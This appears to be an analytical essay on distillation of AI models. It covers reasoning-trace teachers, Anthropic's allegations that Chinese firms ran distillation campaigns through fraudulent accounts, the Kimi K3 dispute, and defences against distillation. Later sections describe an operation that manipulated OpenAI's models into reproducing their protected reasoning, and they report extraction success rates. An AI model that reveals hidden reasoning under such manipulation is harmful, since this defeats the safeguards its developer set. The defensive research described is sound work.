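MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME and 52.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of software repair than SWE-bench Verified. Its weakest result among the main tests was 46.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 66.7%. Microsoft had not trained MAI-Thinking-1 on that kind of task. In the human comparisons, it won 49% and lost 45% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and won 43% and lost 52% against the stronger Claude Opus 4.6.

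### Model-written text in web data

According to Microsoft AI, reinforcement learning began from a model that had never seen a reasoning trace. This is difficult to guarantee because the training data included web pages up to September 2025 and PDFs up to December 2025, and anyone could read and repost R1's traces from January 2025. Microsoft excluded Hugging Face, which hosts many public sets of traces, and filtered the rest for text written by AI. But it describes its methods for removing leaked test questions as imperfect, and unlabelled traces are harder to recognise than known questions.

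DeepSeek's base model was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have learned from those models indirectly, although DeepSeek says it did not include their answers on purpose. Similarly, the safest reading of Microsoft's claim is that the company did not add traces deliberately.

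To rule out leaked traces, DeepSeek ran a small experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own chat version. A model can therefore learn to reason better without seeing a reasoning model's traces. The experiment can't show how much of a score like 97% would remain without such traces, because it used a far smaller model that scored far lower.

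### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, by contrast, used teacher models before reinforcement learning when it trained Inkling, an open-weight model released in July 2026. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that the company first fine-tuned Inkling on synthetic data from other open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Most of the computation after pretraining then went into reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks that people and models had created.

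Inkling is a useful comparison because it is almost the same size as MAI-Thinking-1, with 975 billion total parameters and 41 billion active per token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the scores for Inkling, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Fable 5, which was then one of the strongest models available.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
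| AIME 2026 | 94.5% | 97.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2% | 87.2% | 87.9% | 92.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.5% | 77.6% | 76.8% | 95.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 52.8% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 80.0% |

Inkling leads MAI-Thinking-1 on all four tests, by only 1.5 to 4.1 points. Both are more than 25 points behind Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro. The two companies used different pretraining data, and Inkling trained on about 45 trillion tokens, so even this small lead may not come from the teacher. At this size, the lack of an outside teacher seems to have done little harm to the final performance of Microsoft's model.

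Thinking Machines Lab also had to do reinforcement learning, even though it started from a teacher's outputs. Microsoft ran thousands of updates with up to 12,000 attempts in each, and 2,500 full updates would come to 30 million attempts. The two companies may therefore have done reinforcement learning on a broadly similar scale.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. Yue and colleagues argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but that the base models solved more problems when both had a few hundred attempts. This suggests that training made each model favor its most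 promising methods and try others less often.

Kim and colleagues offer an explanation. In their experiments, reinforcement learning made models more accurate on easier questions and less accurate on the hardest ones, so the number of problems they could solve at all did not grow. This is consistent with how GRPO works, since a problem with no successful attempts contributes nothing to an update while other problems continue to change the model.

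*ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. NVIDIA's researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 updates on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and instruction following. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt, and it improved more in areas where the starting model was weaker. However, the starting model was the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, so it had already learned from R1's traces. The experiment is good evidence that long reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities, but it doesn't show that a small model can do this without a teacher.

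Real pretraining datasets are too large for anyone to know exactly what a base model has seen. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems. Reinforcement learning added ability, measured over 128 attempts, when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. It did not help in the same way with problems that were already easy or far too hard. On this evidence, both sides are right under different conditions, and the result a developer gets depends on the choice of problems.

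The distinction between sharpening and new ability is also less clear on long problems, where greater reliability at each step can amount to a new ability. Suppose a solution has three steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in a thousand attempts, so a group of 128 attempts will usually contain no success. If practicing each step on easier problems raises its success rate to 80% per step, it will solve the hard problem 51% of the time.

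This approach depends on easier problems that require the same steps as the harder ones. If a step never appears in any of the model's attempts, reinforcement learning cannot reward it. A teacher's trace can show the model that step.

### What a teacher saves

For a large model, a teacher mainly shortens the early part of training. DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU hours to train R1-Zero and 41,000 to train R1, but only 5,000 to create the fine-tuning data. A later developer that can get R1's traces avoids most of that computation.

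The financial saving was modest in 2025. DeepSeek's three items add up to about $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour, excluding failed experiments and the cost of the base model. Reinforcement learning runs have since grown much larger. Microsoft's largest run used 4,864 chips, enough to match the total chip-hours of DeepSeek's three items in about 30 hours, and each chip is much faster than DeepSeek's.

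The time that distillation saves is probably more valuable than the computation it saves. Microsoft had to stabilise its training method, recover from collapsed runs and build several hundred thousand checked tasks while its model was learning to reason from scratch. A company that starts with a teacher's traces can have a competent model before it finishes building such tasks, although it will need them later to get as far as Inkling did.

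Distillation may give small models abilities they could not otherwise gain. The strongest evidence is the 26-point gap on AIME between DeepSeek's two 32-billion-parameter models, and DeepSeek's early failures with smaller models also support this. The developer of a small model can first train a large model with reinforcement learning and then distill it, as DeepSeek and Alibaba did. A developer that can't afford to train the large model has to distill someone else's.

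## How much distillation has helped followers catch up

The open projects published their training sets, so anyone can see what their student models learned from. Companies near the frontier rarely publish theirs, so evidence about distillation by these followers, most of them Chinese, comes mainly from an American competitor, American and Chinese officials, and researchers who train open models. The evidence leaves little doubt that Chinese developers have trained on American models' outputs, but it is far less certain how much of their progress came from doing so.

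### Anthropic's allegations

The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In February, the company alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that a June letter to two US senators accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of conducting over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts.

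The table gives Anthropic's counts and the abilities it believes each company was seeking. The entry on Alibaba's aims comes from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the American think tank SCSP.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, rewritten answers to politically sensitive questions |
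| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |

If the allegations are right, these companies used Claude for nearly every job that data vendors pay people to do. They collected its answers to train on, and DeepSeek had it grade other answers against rubrics. DeepSeek also gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them, which produces something like a reasoning trace. Anthropic says such campaigns can also aim to generate the tens of thousands of tasks a developer needs for reinforcement learning.

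Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. The Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days and averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and matched data from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It has not published the underlying records, and SCSP labels the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and used the February post to argue for limits on chip exports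 to China.

Interconnected argues that distillation is mainly a fallback for independent developers, and the newsletter took Anthropic's silence about the large companies as support. Anthropic has since attributed the largest distillation campaign it has reported to Alibaba, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. Claude's answers may be a cheaper or better source of training data for coding and tool use than anything Alibaba's other businesses produce.

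### From exchanges to training data

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert converted the February counts of exchanges into tokens. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, which he worked on, had about 20 billion tokens. He thought a set ten times as large would be reasonable and that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training. The same assumption gives about 290 to 720 billion tokens for Alibaba.

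At the illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $3 million to $8 million. That is less than 2% of the $500 million that, by the Forbes estimate, the six largest Chinese developers spend each year with American data-labelling firms. If both figures are roughly right, Chinese developers still buy human data on a large scale despite having access to Claude.

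The number of tokens is a poor guide to how much a model improved, however. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and guessed that a small team had been running an experiment. Yet 3.8 billion tokens is close to Epoch AI's estimate for distilling R1, and s1 used only 1,000 examples. A small dataset can greatly improve a model that has not yet learned to reason, but it can have almost no effect once the model has.

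The token estimate is also uncertain because Anthropic does not define "exchange". A coding agent typically sends a new request after every command it runs, and each request repeats the conversation so far. If a task takes 40 requests and Anthropic counts each one as an exchange, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cover about 325,000 tasks. That is still more than three times the 100,000 traces in the OpenThoughts-Agent set. But adding up the tokens in every request would count much of the text many times.

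Developers don't necessarily train on everything they collect. On Interconnects, Lambert writes that a model is commonly used to clean and refine existing data, spending many tokens to produce a few good ones. Other exchanges may be tests or failed experiments. The remaining data may still not suit the student, as the OpenThoughts group found when the highest-scoring teachers produced weaker students. But the counts could also understate the total, since they cover only the Claude accounts that Anthropic detected, and a developer can query other American models.

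A company short of chips can also obtain computing power through a stronger model's outputs. Lambert points out that getting access to a forbidden API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors and setting them up. A follower that buys a million traces has in effect rented the machines that generated them. Distillation can therefore speed up a follower's progress even where the human data it replaces would have been affordable.

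### How much computation distillation saves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to estimate how much distillation helps followers. Anthropic had spent more than ten times as much on computation in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and Epoch asked whether distillation could make up the difference. It concluded that distillation probably cuts a follower's computing costs several-fold, but not tenfold.

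Without distillation, a developer would need several times as much pretraining computation to match the GPQA scores of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, and orders of magnitude more to match their MATH scores. Epoch AI distrusts these figures because they differ so widely between the two tests. A saving that holds only for competition-style mathematics is weak evidence of a model's general ability.

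Epoch AI's broader evidence is more limited. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Other improvements also contributed, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's small "mini" models are another clue, since they probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

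Olmo 3 is evidence of a saving in tokens, and the mini models are evidence of a saving in parameters. Training computation depends on both, so neither gives the total saving unless the other quantity stays the same. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of a several-fold saving, and Epoch AI calls its own conclusion weak.

If distillation cuts the computation needed for training by a factor of four, a follower with a tenth of the frontier's computing budget can train as if it had four tenths, which still leaves the frontier with 2.5 times as much. The follower also needs computation for experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu use much more on these than on their final training runs. A teacher's outputs can make some experiments unnecessary, but the follower still has to find out which data and methods suit its own model.

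Besides the limits of small students and the continuing need for reinforcement learning, Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. Frontier developers can also withhold their strongest models. For followers to catch up through distillation, it must help them more than it helps the leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI also distil their own models, so only the part of the benefit that comes from having a stronger teacher closes the gap.

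### The Kimi K3 dispute

These arguments became a diplomatic dispute in July 2026. On 16 July, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027. But Moonshot AI's own announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), placed the model behind both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

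Six days later Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. According to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, he described an internal platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He did not explain how the government knew this. Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop before the article appeared.

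Kratsios also said that Moonshot had trained its models on GB300 servers, advanced American hardware that it had either newly acquired or used through Thailand. If so, extra computing power could explain part of K3's progress, and we can't tell from his accusation how much came from that and how much from distillation.

The main objection to the charge is timing. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, and the company switched off access to Fable worldwide. The restrictions were temporary, but K3 came out less than five weeks after they began. Moonshot says that, late in the project, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising low-level chip code, so a capable model existed well before the launch. Lambert concludes that distillation from Fable probably had no effect on K3.

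That conclusion seems right for most of K3's training, though the timing does not rule out a late contribution from Fable. Moonshot's benchmark notes include results for Fable on the company's own coding test, so someone testing for Moonshot had access to Fable before 16 July. Developers can also start collecting traces quickly. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But a few weeks leave little time to collect traces, fine-tune a model of this size and then run long reinforcement learning.

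The objection applies only to Fable. By February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of collecting 3.4 million exchanges with earlier Claude models, and those could have reached K3 through midtraining or fine-tuning. The dates fit the claim that K3 learned partly from older models much better than the White House's charge that Moonshot copied the newest American model.

### What Moonshot built itself

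K3's design is evidence that Moonshot did substantial work. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes three main changes. The first replaces standard attention in three quarters of the attention layers with Kimi Delta Attention. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long texts, while Kimi Delta Attention keeps a running summary of fixed size. The second change lets late layers draw directly on the output of much earlier ones. The third divides parts of the network into 896 specialised sections, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token.

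A student model cannot learn a design like this by imitating Claude's answers, because they don't show how Claude works internally. Moonshot did borrow design ideas from other developers, but it got them from published research. K3 uses an attention method from DeepSeek-V2 and builds on DeepSeek-V3's method of distributing work among its experts.

Moonshot reports that K3 turns computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its previous generation, K2. The gain may not all be Moonshot's own work, because it includes improved "training and data recipes" as well as the new design, and the better data could include a teacher's outputs. The figure also compares K3 only with K2, so it doesn't measure how far K3 caught up with American models, whose efficiency was improving too.

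K3's later training relied heavily on Moonshot's own models. The company trained nine specialist teachers, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into a single model. It also created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated computers in which an agent can work, over training and testing, which it would not have needed if it were only copying Claude's answers.

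*Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, emphasizes this openness and contrasts it with the secrecy of OpenAI and Anthropic. The published designs are good evidence that Moonshot can innovate, but they do little to rebut the charge of distillation, which concerns data. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* lists the training datasets among the things Moonshot had not disclosed at launch. Even the nine in-house teacher models could have been trained initially on traces that an outside model wrote.

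*On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* calls Moonshot's K3 model "somewhat distilled" and judges it closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining. We would expect this pattern if K3 had been trained on Claude's outputs, because followers use a teacher's outputs mostly in post-training. But strong reinforcement learning would produce the same pattern, and Moonshot clearly invested in that.

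### The main reason or one factor

US officials have made increasingly strong claims about China as a whole. Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) reports on an April White House memo. That same month, the State Department told embassies to draw attention to alleged theft by Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot (Quartz, 2026). In September, a US advisory publicly accused Chinese companies of targeted, industrial-scale distillation.

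The strongest claim that distillation helped followers catch up comes from an unnamed US official in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. The official said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

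Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. These are better evidence that the practice is common than anonymous opinion is. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

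A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because a team pays for an expensive query once and can then train on the answer repeatedly. The documents also describe companies that sell software to automate the process and specialist workers who prepare the material, so distillation creates some human work.

In an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, Reuters found researchers linked to the Chinese military using American models to train small, specialised systems that run on local machines (summarised in ChinaTechNews, *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems*, 2026).

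Neither review can show that distillation brought Chinese developers close to the frontier. Many of the projects were meant to produce small models for particular jobs, and some used teachers that were no longer leading models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o, by then almost two years old, to write plans for coordinating programming agents. The o1 project's own researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

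Chinese officials have given two responses that are hard to reconcile. According to a US official, at talks in Chengdu in July they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments. The Commerce Ministry, in a statement available in English as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, said that the American accusations lacked any evidence and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models.

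The ministry is right that the copying runs both ways, as Thinking Machines Lab's use of Kimi K2.5 for Inkling shows, and that the White House published no evidence about K3. But "no evidence" is too strong for Chinese developers in general, because Alibaba's own researchers have described training Qwen models on OpenAI's outputs. The ministry also argues that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to be copies, but like the timing defence of K3, this argument does not apply to older teachers.

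Benchmark trends do not settle the dispute. SCSP measures the gap between the best American and Chinese models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into one score. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The January low coincided with the release of DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' reasoning traces, while DeepSeek credits reinforcement learning in its report. SCSP acknowledges that the index cannot separate a developer's own progress from gains due to distillation.

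### Whether the contribution is shrinking

Researchers who train open models tend to think officials overstate the effect of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that distillation is far from the main source of Chinese progress and that losing access to American models would not hold Chinese developers back much. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, so he has practical experience with the technique but is not neutral.

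He argues that teacher text mainly gives the model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning. Without a teacher, a developer can sample many attempts at each problem, keep the correct ones, fine-tune on them and repeat. This works, though it wastes some computation. In his experience, the hard part is usually environments that lack variety, rewards the model can exploit and verifiers that make mistakes, rather than getting the first few successes.

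Lambert also expects distillation to matter less as developers do more reinforcement learning, but he still thinks it helps a lot when a developer enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American developers are far ahead. A follower could collect problems, have a frontier model solve them and use the solutions for a first round of fine-tuning.

Anthropic's allegations complicate this view because they describe followers using Claude for more than text to imitate. If Claude writes tasks and grades attempts, it helps with the stage that Beren and Lambert regard as the follower's own work. Beren also lists obtaining varied tasks as an obstacle. Distillation would then substitute for the experts who build environments as well as those who write demonstrations.

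The alleged quantities are modest compared with a full training program. Tens of thousands of tasks are a useful addition, but Microsoft prepared more than 265,000 software tasks for a single specialist model. Grading through another company's API is even harder to scale. Inkling made over 30 million attempts during reinforcement learning, and having Claude grade each one separately would take more exchanges than Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's whole campaign.

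Lambert's further claim that developers could not afford to use Fable in this way is less convincing. If Fable read 10,000 tokens for each of those attempts, at an illustrative $10 per million, and wrote a 500-token judgment at its listed price of $50 per million, the total would be about $3.75 million. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May. The stronger reasons against it are that the requests would be conspicuous and that model graders are unreliable. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are more consistent with building or testing a grader than with running one throughout training.

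Strong open-weight models are another reason to expect followers to rely less on Claude. A follower can now distil from models such as GLM-5.2 or K3 without opening a fraudulent account. Some people call this "distillation washing" because they think the open models learned from Claude and pass on its abilities. Lambert doubts that this fully explains the practice, because open models are sometimes better teachers for practical reasons. If he is right, followers may distil as much as ever while depending less on American companies.

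### Telling copied gains from a developer's own

Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude, and many people take this as proof of copying. Lambert agrees that it probably comes from fine-tuning on Claude's text. But a model can also pick up the name in other ways. Web pages contain many conversations with Claude, just as the pages in DeepSeek's pretraining data contained answers from OpenAI's models. The name can also come from an open training set or an open-weight teacher, and software built for Claude may include instructions that identify whatever model is running as Claude.

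Even when a model calls itself Claude because of deliberate distillation, the name doesn't show how much the model gained. A few thousand unfiltered examples could teach a model the name, and a developer that trained on billions of Claude's tokens could remove it with a simple filter. The test is therefore most likely to identify developers who cleaned their data carelessly.

K3's public weights allow a better test. Anthropic has the answers Claude gave to the accounts it linked to Moonshot. It could measure the probability K3 assigns to those answers, and compare it with the figure for similar answers Claude gave to other customers. If K3 assigned a much higher probability to the first group, and a model from an unconnected developer did not, Moonshot probably trained on them. This would be far stronger evidence than a name, although reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning might have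 reduced the difference.

To measure the benefit, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the teacher's data and keep everything else the same. Only the followers could run this experiment on their own models, and they have little reason to publish the result. The closest public comparison, between Inkling and MAI-Thinking-1, suggests at most a small benefit for a large model, but the two models were also pretrained differently.

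An effective block on access would be a rougher test of the competing accounts. If distillation is the main reason the gap narrowed, Chinese progress should slow sharply and stay slow, especially in coding and tool use, where Anthropic says most of the alleged copying took place. Interconnected expects only a temporary setback, worst for independent developers such as Moonshot and MiniMax. The shutdown of Fable in June was too short to show which is right, and older Claude models could still serve as teachers. The effects of a longer block would be hard to isolate if Washington tightened chip controls at the same time, as it said in November it would, because a shortage of computing power would slow the same companies.

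## What happens when developers withhold their models' reasoning

A frontier developer that sells access to its model has to give customers answers, but not the reasoning behind them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already hide the full reasoning trace or replace it with a short summary. Developers can also rewrite traces, check who opens accounts and forbid customers to train on the outputs. Each measure hinders honest users as well as developers trying to distill the model.

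### Traces, summaries and bare answers

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a student model learns when it sees more or less of the teacher's work. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and the teachers were three commercial models. The tests were GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, and the harder MATH.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
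|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and bare answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Student models trained on summaries of the reasoning did worse than those trained on full traces, but they still learned a useful amount, generally more than from answers alone.

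The untrained student's scores are so low that it probably failed to give answers in the expected form, so the student trained only on final answers is the fairer baseline. On GSM8K, that student had learned to state an answer without working it out, and it got almost every problem wrong. On MATH, training on Gemini's traces raised the score by less than a point over training on answers alone, so hiding a trace protects little when the student is too small to learn much from it.

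OpenAI found a similar advantage for full traces in coding and defensive security work, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). Students trained on exact traces beat those trained on high-level summaries, even after a light round of reinforcement learning. A follower that gets only summaries therefore can't make up the difference with a little extra training of its own.

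O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them to follow what an agent is doing. A trace is often the first sign that an agent is making a mistake, even though it is not always a reliable account of the model's reasoning. Someone who sees only a summary may not notice the mistake until the agent has deleted the wrong files.

### Rewriting traces for readers but not for students

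*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise called PART, which rewrites a reasoning trace so that people can still follow it but a student model learns less from it.

It first removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". These words tell a reader almost nothing, but they have a large effect on training. For each token, the squared size of the training signal, measured at the student's logits, is

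‖∇‖² = Σᵢ pᵢ² + 1 − 2p_y

where pᵢ is the probability the student gives to token i, and p_y is its probability for the token the teacher actually wrote. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.9, the result is 0.02. If it gave that token only 0.1, the result is 1.62, or 81 times as much. Students find self-talk hard to predict, so it accounts for a disproportionate share of what changes in them.

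PART then moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that supports it. In the problem about 7 to the power 2026, a rewritten trace would state that the remainder is 2 before dividing 2026 by 4. A person can read the steps in either order, but a student that imitates this order has to guess the remainder before calculating it.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 students on original and rewritten traces and averaged their scores on four tests of mathematics, code and science.

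| Student | Number of traces | Original traces | Rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 17,000 | 32.4 | 25.9 |
| 7 billion | 17,000 | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| 7 billion | 114,000 | 56.1 | 43.6 |
| 14 billion | 17,000 | 60.8 | 49.8 |
| 32 billion | 17,000 | 69.8 | 63.7 |

Collecting more data did not solve the follower's problem, since the 7-billion-parameter student did worse with 114,000 rewritten traces than with 17,000 originals. But the largest student kept more than 90% of its score with rewritten traces, so they would still be valuable to a follower with a good pretrained model.

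PART has little downside for honest users. A rewriting model with 1.5 billion parameters adds about 4% to the computation needed to run a large reasoning model. In a survey of 31 people, most judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals, and they clearly preferred them to summaries. However, the survey did not test whether readers could still spot mistakes in the traces.

Heavier rewriting can protect a model better, but it can also make the traces worse for readers. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student that scored 74.9% on GSM8K after training on clean traces, 13.6% after training on rewritten traces and 6.1% after training on answers alone. Their rewriting was nearly as effective as hiding the trace. However, Allouah and colleagues found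 that this kind of rewriting can significantly reduce the quality of a trace.

### Changing how the teacher writes

A developer can also interfere while the model is writing. Allouah and colleagues propose mixing the teacher's probabilities at each token with those of a small model that stands in for the student:

p ∝ p_T^(1−γ) · p_S^γ

Here p_T is the teacher's probability, p_S is the small model's, and γ sets the strength of the defence. If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the small model gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and γ is 0.5, the mixture gives them about 0.56, 0.30 and 0.15. This moves the teacher's output towards what a small model would have written anyway, so a small model learns less from training on it. An older method, antidistillation sampling, estimates which tokens would help a student most and makes the teacher avoid them.

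The researchers tested both defences on students that weighted every trace equally and on students that gave more weight to the traces that helped them most. The table shows the results on GSM8K.

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student, equal weights | Student, chosen weights | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
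| Mixing with a small model | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |

The effect of antidistillation sampling shrinks from 23 points to about 5 when the student is selective. The method also gives paying customers five more wrong answers per hundred and makes them wait almost three times as long. Mixing offers a somewhat better trade-off, but it lowers the teacher's accuracy by nearly as much as it lowers a selective student's. Allouah and colleagues regard their figures as a lower limit on what a determined distiller could recover. They also tested another type of defence and found evidence that the weakness is not specific to antidistillation sampling. Ding and colleagues did not test PART on a selective student.

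### Guarding accounts and hidden reasoning

Hiding a trace works only if nobody can get the model to reveal it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, active since early July, that had manipulated the company's models into reproducing their protected reasoning. The operators did not break encryption or access stored conversations. Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot of trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces. Researchers have also shown that a separate model can reconstruct detailed reasoning from the visible summaries and answers, though the reconstruction may not match the original.

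OpenAI has since made extraction much harder. O'Shei reports that in the company's internal tests, attempts to recover protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. These results cover only the kinds of attack that OpenAI's testers tried. The company's account, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, describes using these protections alongside investigations of coordinated campaigns.

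Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that distillers collect around 90 to 99 per cent less data. Anthropic can measure only the campaigns it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller.

Even a reduction of that size could leave enough data to be useful. Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. If Anthropic's percentages applied to that total, 1.5 to 40 billion tokens would remain, compared with the roughly 4 billion needed to distill R1. The new defences should therefore hurt a follower that wants a steady supply of data across many fields more than one that needs a cold start in a single field.

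Blocking attempts to extract reasoning also affects some legitimate customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, but adds that Anthropic may charge for legitimate requests whose answers it blocks. If the rate applies per request, an agent that makes 40 requests per task could trigger a false alarm in up to 4% of its tasks.

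Verifying accounts is a cruder measure. Anthropic tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups because distillers had exploited those routes most often. The extra checks fall on students, researchers and small companies. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, according to *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026). Resellers replace banned accounts with new ones, so Anthropic now shares technical clues with other developers and cloud companies, which may see the same operators on their own systems.

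### Contracts and the law

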